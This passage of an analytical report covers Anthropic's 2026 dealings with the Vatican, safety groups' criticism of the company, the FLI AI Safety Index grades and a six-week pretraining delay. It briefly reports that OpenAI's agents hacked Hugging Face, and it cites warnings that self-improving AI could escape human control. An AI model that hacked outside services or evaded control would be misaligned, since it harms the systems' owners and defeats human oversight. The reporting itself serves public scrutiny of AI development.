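Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns against harmful technology, called the unease about Olah's presence a "valid concern". He thought Anthropic deserved credit for doing things its rivals were not, but he worried that the launch might seem to endorse the idea that companies can safely build superintelligent AI as long as they understand what it is thinking. He said that nobody yet knows how to control such systems, and that the world would not be safe just because Anthropic won the race to build them. This objection applies even if everyone at Anthropic is honest, because a company can improve the way people build a technology while making it look more acceptable to build it at all.

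Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, a group critical of large AI companies, told Fauria (2026) that conversations about making AI ethical assume that companies will build it. He wanted people to ask first "whether we want to be building these things at all". Religious leaders who help refine Claude's character are working on a later question, what Claude should be like, though they have not necessarily accepted that it should exist.

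Green answers the charge of ethics washing by arguing that religious thinkers would quickly notice insincerity and that the backlash would hurt the company. But the companies he advised in 2018 do not seem to have suffered much for ignoring his advice. Carissa Véliz, an AI ethicist at the University of Oxford, would judge executives by what they do and what their business model encourages, rather than by their sincerity. By that standard, Anthropic's best evidence is its refusal of the Pentagon's terms, but the company took that position for its own reasons, and nobody has shown that a priest persuaded it.

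Anthropic may also have gained politically in the United States, because the encyclical lent the Church's authority to the general cause of AI regulation. Anthropic publicly supported regulation and had given money to a political group that backed candidates who agreed. Four days before the launch, President Trump postponed an order on AI regulation after objections from technology executives and his adviser David Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain regulation that would favour it. The partnership may therefore have helped the case for binding rules, whereas the usual fear is that a partnership will delay them. But Leo asked for laws that protect workers and limit the power of private companies, and it is not clear that Anthropic would welcome all of them.

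The Vatican has also not said publicly what would make it end the relationship. Leon Sullivan did set such a condition when he gave South Africa two years to abolish apartheid. Leo had set up a Vatican commission on AI shortly before the launch, and its members could write the Vatican's conditions. Without stated conditions, Anthropic can point to a continuing dialogue almost whatever it does next.

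### Did other developers follow?

Other developers were also talking to religious leaders, some of them long before Anthropic. Microsoft was doing so publicly by 2020, and the Associated Press describes its religious outreach as vigorous. Representatives of Google, Meta and Amazon have met with the Vatican. Since 2024 the Pontifical Gregorian University in Rome has held an annual forum for AI companies and Catholic organisations.

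Anthropic may have been the first developer to let clergy comment on the document it uses to shape a model, and to give religious scholars long sessions with the programmers. Evidence that these practices spread would be a rival adopting one of them and naming Anthropic or the Vatican as a reason. Meetings alone are not enough, and neither is a public document about model behaviour, because OpenAI published its Model Spec in May 2024, well before Anthropic contacted Camosy.

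The closest thing to a shared effort is the Faith-AI Covenant. A Geneva-based interfaith organisation arranged its first roundtable in New York around the start of May 2026, where representatives of companies including Anthropic and OpenAI met leaders of several religions (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 8 May 2026). Joanna Shields, a former British minister for internet safety and one of the organisers' partners, said the eventual aim was a "set of norms or principles", according to Ground News' *Tech is turning increasingly to religion*.

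The Covenant has one advantage over the Vatican's arrangement with Anthropic: no developer can present its attendance as a special distinction. But it could repeat the history of the Rome Call, because principles that every large company and every religion can accept are likely to be ones the companies already have. To be more useful, the Covenant would need commitments that a company could visibly fail to keep, such as publishing what religious advisers recommended and which recommendations it rejected.

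OpenAI and Anthropic also seem to want different things from religion. Altman said in 2025 that ChatGPT should reflect a "weighted average" of humanity's moral views. That goal gives OpenAI reason to survey as many people as possible, but little reason to spend two days with 15 theologians. Anthropic wants Claude to have a good character, so long conversations with people who study moral formation are more useful to it. If OpenAI never holds similar meetings, that may be because it disagrees with Anthropic about what a chatbot's values should be, rather than because it cares less about them.

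## AI safety groups divided over Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic's founders had close ties to the AI safety movement, the researchers and campaign groups who try to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. In 2026 that movement split over the company. Some members still regarded Anthropic as the best partner available in the industry, while others had concluded that its reputation for caution was helping it build dangerous technology faster. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company".

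### A useful ally

Safety groups and Anthropic have often wanted the same laws. In 2025 Anthropic supported California's Senate Bill 53, which Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation, had helped sponsor. Amodei also opposed a federal proposal that year to stop states from regulating AI. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that backs candidates who favour AI regulation. Meanwhile, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was helping fund a rival group that wanted lighter rules. Campaigners who refused to work with any developer would have gone without the support of a company willing to say it could accept the law.

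In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) makes a broader case for strengthening a cautious developer. He argues that the danger from AI depends heavily on how companies build it, and that a careful company can make its competitors' models safer as well as its own. Rivals can copy the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, and competition for staff gives them a reason to. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices made them choose it. "Almost without fail", he writes, those companies then take much more interest in those practices.

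Amodei thinks the company in the lead can best influence its rivals' practices, although he admits that a leader also speeds up the whole field. His argument depends on which effect is larger, but his evidence covers only the first. It is also anecdotal, since he calls the practice "X" and names no company that adopted it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that people who want a job at Anthropic may praise a practice just to fit in, which would mislead rivals about what recruits value. He also notes that Amodei concedes a company in second place can still improve its rivals' practices. If so, Anthropic could keep some of its good influence without trying to stay in the lead, though nobody has measured how much it would lose.

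### Whose interests do the rules serve?

David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, thought Anthropic's support for regulation was a commercial tactic. In October 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay describing AI as "a real and mysterious creature". Sacks replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", 404 Media reported. Regulatory capture means bending regulation to serve the companies it covers. Amodei (2025) responded that month in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, stressing how much he agreed with the administration, including with Vice President JD Vance on the benefits of AI.

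The Californian law is a poor example of what Sacks described. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so it does little to keep start-ups out of the market. But the milder charge that the company prefers rules it already meets is harder to dismiss.

Safety advocates made a similar complaint a year later, in October 2026, after the press obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. They told Stanciuc (2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*) that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Mowshowitz (2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*) found it stronger in some ways and weaker in others than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress. He thought it was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Nathan Calvin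 of Encode, who had sided with Anthropic in California, was now arguing with Amodei in public.

Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, explained that the draft put the company's published proposals into legal language and left out some measures the company wants passed. Mowshowitz (2026) was unpersuaded. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he argued that legislators treat a draft as a statement of what a company wants, so Anthropic had begun the negotiation with a compromise.

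Anthropic said it would revise the bill. Six weeks after the leak, Amodei wrote in an essay that a federal law should mainly set a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas, and that complying with it should not protect companies from lawsuits. The company promised changes in response to critics' objections to particular provisions. This is the clearest sign in 2026 of critics changing Anthropic's position, though the wording of a revised bill would be better evidence than the essay.

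### "Not a safe AI company"

Until September 2026, Anthropic had largely escaped the public criticism directed at OpenAI, according to Fortune (2026). Its reputation may have protected it, but there was also more to criticize at OpenAI, whose agents had hacked Hugging Face that summer. Then Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic. He said the two cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety, Fortune reported.

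Two of his colleagues backed some of his claims while still working at Anthropic. One of them, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence. In this instance at least, staff could evidently criticise Anthropic in public and keep their jobs.

An Anthropic spokesperson responded that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The company also cited its Responsible Scaling Policy as a guide to when it should slow development, seven months after dropping the policy's promise to pause.

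The Center for AI Safety released *The MisAnthropic Statement* the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. The sale raised more than $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*. The statement concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The signers argue that Anthropic warns this could concentrate power and escape human control, "yet races to build it first". They accuse the company of using its safety branding to win over investors, employees and the public while it weakened its pledges and lobbied for self-serving rules.

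*‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, in a separate announcement, the Center cited the dropped pause pledge and accused Anthropic of lobbying to weaken safety bills. The Center also objected that the company warned the public about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as an advantage.

The organisers acknowledge that Anthropic's rivals are in the same race. They single out Anthropic because it alone presents itself as a safety company and, in their view, uses that reputation for commercial and political gain. This is selective engagement through special criticism instead of special approval. The organisers have a point, since a developer that never promised restraint has no such reputation to exploit. But other developers could conclude that promising less is safer. The Future of Life Institute had graded xAI's safety record F that July, yet xAI faced no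 comparable statement.

### A coalition without a demand

More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. They included the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Leaders of groups that want to pause AI development signed, and so did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Tristan Harris also signed, though he had said after the Vatican launch that Anthropic deserved some credit for doing what its rivals were not.

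The wide range of signers makes the statement hard to dismiss as one faction's grudge. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center, told reporters that the signers "disagree on almost everything" apart from the danger of a company that mistakes its own dominance for the greater good. Their disagreements also make the statement less useful as guidance, because Anthropic could not satisfy all of them. A pause campaigner who signs a complaint about "self-serving regulation" probably thinks the rules are too weak. An accelerationist who signs the same words may think the rules are too strict for Anthropic's smaller competitors, which was roughly Sacks's view.

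The MisAnthropic signers also did not tell Anthropic what to do. They urge people to "reject" the company's attempt to gain power, but set no condition under which they would withdraw the criticism. By contrast, the groups boycotting Nestlé had reduced their demands to four by late 1983, and Nestlé ended the boycott by agreeing to them. The signers' approach makes sense if their aim was to warn investors and recruits, but it gives Anthropic little reason to change.

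One signer, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a more specific argument the next day in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, writing as So8res (2026). He took seriously the defence that Anthropic cannot stop the race and can at least run it more safely than others. He was unsure whether that could justify building superintelligence, but he argued that a company taking on such a responsibility must also do everything in its power to change the circumstances that force it to race. By this standard, Anthropic's lobbying matters as much as its safeguards, and the October draft counts heavily against the company.

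Amodei's essay, published twelve days after the statement, contains an answer to its main charge. He denied that the race to the top is a rush to finish a safe AI before competitors finish an unsafe one. He added that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that it would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

Some critics rejected the choice between condemning Anthropic and defending it. Mowshowitz had written in October that a company can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment". Someone who agrees with him could work with Anthropic on one bill and oppose the company on the next, as Encode did. American environmental groups tended to protest less against a company after one of them partnered with it, but METR's years of work with Anthropic did not have that effect on the Center for AI Safety.

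### Grading nine developers at once

Critics can also avoid favouring one developer by putting the same questions to every developer and publishing the answers. They need no company's permission to do this, and no company benefits from being the only one examined. The best-known attempt is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Its summer edition covers nine developers and uses 37 indicators in six areas, from tests for dangerous abilities to whistleblower protection.

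The institute collected public documents, research and test results up to 3 June, and sent each company a survey about practices that outsiders cannot see. Seven reviewers then graded every company in each area from A to F, against a fixed standard rather than one another. The institute averaged the grades and kept each reviewer's grades confidential. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* named the four companies that did not answer the survey.

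| Developer | Summer 2026 | Winter 2025 | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | D | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | No |
| xAI | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F | D | No |
| Mistral | F | Not graded | No |

Anthropic came first overall in the index and led in five of the six areas. None of the nine companies scored above D+ in existential safety, which covers preparation for AI that could threaten humanity's survival. The index therefore does not contradict the November statement, because the highest-ranked company can still be unsafe. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, and its president, Anthony Aguirre, signed the statement, as did David Krueger, one of the seven reviewers.

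The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. Some had made their pledges depend on what competitors did. The MisAnthropic Statement mentions only Anthropic's retreat. The index can't establish which companies influenced the others, but it makes it harder for the other three to let Anthropic take the blame.

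The four companies that did not answer the survey finished in the last four places. Answering is one of the 37 indicators, and a company that doesn't answer loses the chance to report good practices it has not published. But Z.ai, which answered, scored 0.88 on a scale that runs to 4.3, almost the same as the 0.87 for Alibaba, which did not. A company with few safety practices also has less reason to fill in a form about them, so not answering may reflect weak practices more than it causes low grades.

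Mistral, a French company that lets customers download and modify its models, objected that the index penalises this approach. It told Axios that its customers add whatever safety controls they need, and that it would also be dangerous for a few companies to decide "behind closed doors" what is safe. The objection is fair for indicators that reward control over a model after release, such as the one on whether customers can remove its safeguards. But it does not explain why Mistral had not published a safety framework, which an open developer can write as easily as a closed one.

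Axios also noted that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risks, and that several reviewers share its concerns. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. Readers with other priorities can ignore the overall grade and use the separate grades for each area. A more serious limitation is that much of the evidence consists of documents. METR has read Anthropic's unredacted reports and worked inside the company, whereas the institute's reviewers mostly had to judge what developers chose to disclose.

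It is unclear whether the grades changed companies' behaviour. Tegmark told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies, and that participation had grown from almost nothing to more than half. This is evidence that developers care about their grades. Since the winter edition, however, one company's grade had risen, four had fallen and three had stayed the same. Two new indicators, on military use and safety incidents, may account for some of the decline. Meta, whose grade rose, had published a fuller safety framework, but the institute notes that developers were publishing fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached.

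### Staff at rival companies sign together

When the institute published its index in July, Anthropic and OpenAI had each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. The institute pointed out that none of them offered to go first. They would act only if well-funded companies in several countries, including China, stopped together under terms everyone could verify. They had also not settled what would trigger a pause, what would end it, or who would decide.

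Employees of the leading developers signed a public statement called "Pacing the Frontier" that same month. It had 1,134 signatures on 28 July, according to a copy preserved by akrolsmir (2026). Of these, 533 came from staff at Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The signatories included Amodei, Olah and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division.

More than half of the signers worked for Anthropic's competitors, so concern about the speed of development extended beyond one unusually cautious company, though it seems to have been more common there. Google and Meta each employ many times more people than Anthropic, yet together they supplied fewer than half as many signatures. About a quarter of the signers withheld their names. Some may value their privacy, but others may have expected trouble at work.

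The list is inconclusive evidence of Anthropic's influence, because researchers at OpenAI and Google work with the same technology and could have reached the same view without a rival's example. An employee's signature also doesn't commit the employer to anything. Staff pressure may still matter later. Karnofsky thinks safety policies work mainly by strengthening employees who already care, and a manager who knows that hundreds of colleagues have signed may find it easier to argue for a delay.

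### A six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which he put the delay at six weeks or more, from November to January. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

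He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomed the essay as a step in the right direction but thought making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, probably under an international agreement. His group, the AI Futures Project, would rather pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. A delay at one company slows the whole field much less than it slows that company, because its rivals keep training and its own smaller experiments continue.

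Still, the delay was an action, unlike the July statement and the conditional calls for a pause. In February Anthropic removed its promise to pause, but in November it held back a training run anyway. Critics who took the February change as proof that Anthropic would never slow down alone were too pessimistic. But the old pledge would have required the company to wait until its safeguards were adequate, however long that took.

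The Center for AI Safety's statement may not have prompted the delay, although it appeared twelve days before the announcement. Amodei wrote only that Anthropic had decided "recently", and a training run due to start in November may already have been postponed by the 18th. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, recalls that Amodei had also called for slower development in an essay that September. Hundreds of his employees had signed the July statement. He was also proposing a federal law to limit the pace of development, which is easier to defend if his own company has already accepted such a limit.

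Even if the decision was made in early November, criticism could still have been a cause, because Coxon had resigned in September and safety groups had attacked the draft bill in October. The statement could also have affected when Amodei announced the delay, but not the delay itself. A dated internal record of the decision and its reasons would settle much of this.

OpenAI may have slowed down first. Voss (2026), in *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines*, reports that OpenAI paused its largest reinforcement learning run, a later stage of training, in August, after researchers had rated its GPT-6 Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework. The report comes from a small news site and needs better confirmation. If the report is right, OpenAI cannot have been copying Anthropic's delay, but it was following the kind of written safety policy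 that Anthropic was first to publish. Mowshowitz wrote on 2 December that OpenAI also wanted to pace development, which is a weaker commitment than postponing a particular run. Rivals could hardly have rearranged their training schedules within a few days of Amodei's essay, so their response in early December is weak evidence about his influence either way.

In September Amodei committed Anthropic to another voluntary step, hosting embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. They have since started work, and he writes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommended similar steps for the whole industry. If other developers now admit such evaluators, the government's request will be at least as likely a reason as Anthropic's example. The same was true of government requests when safety policies spread after the Seoul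 summit.
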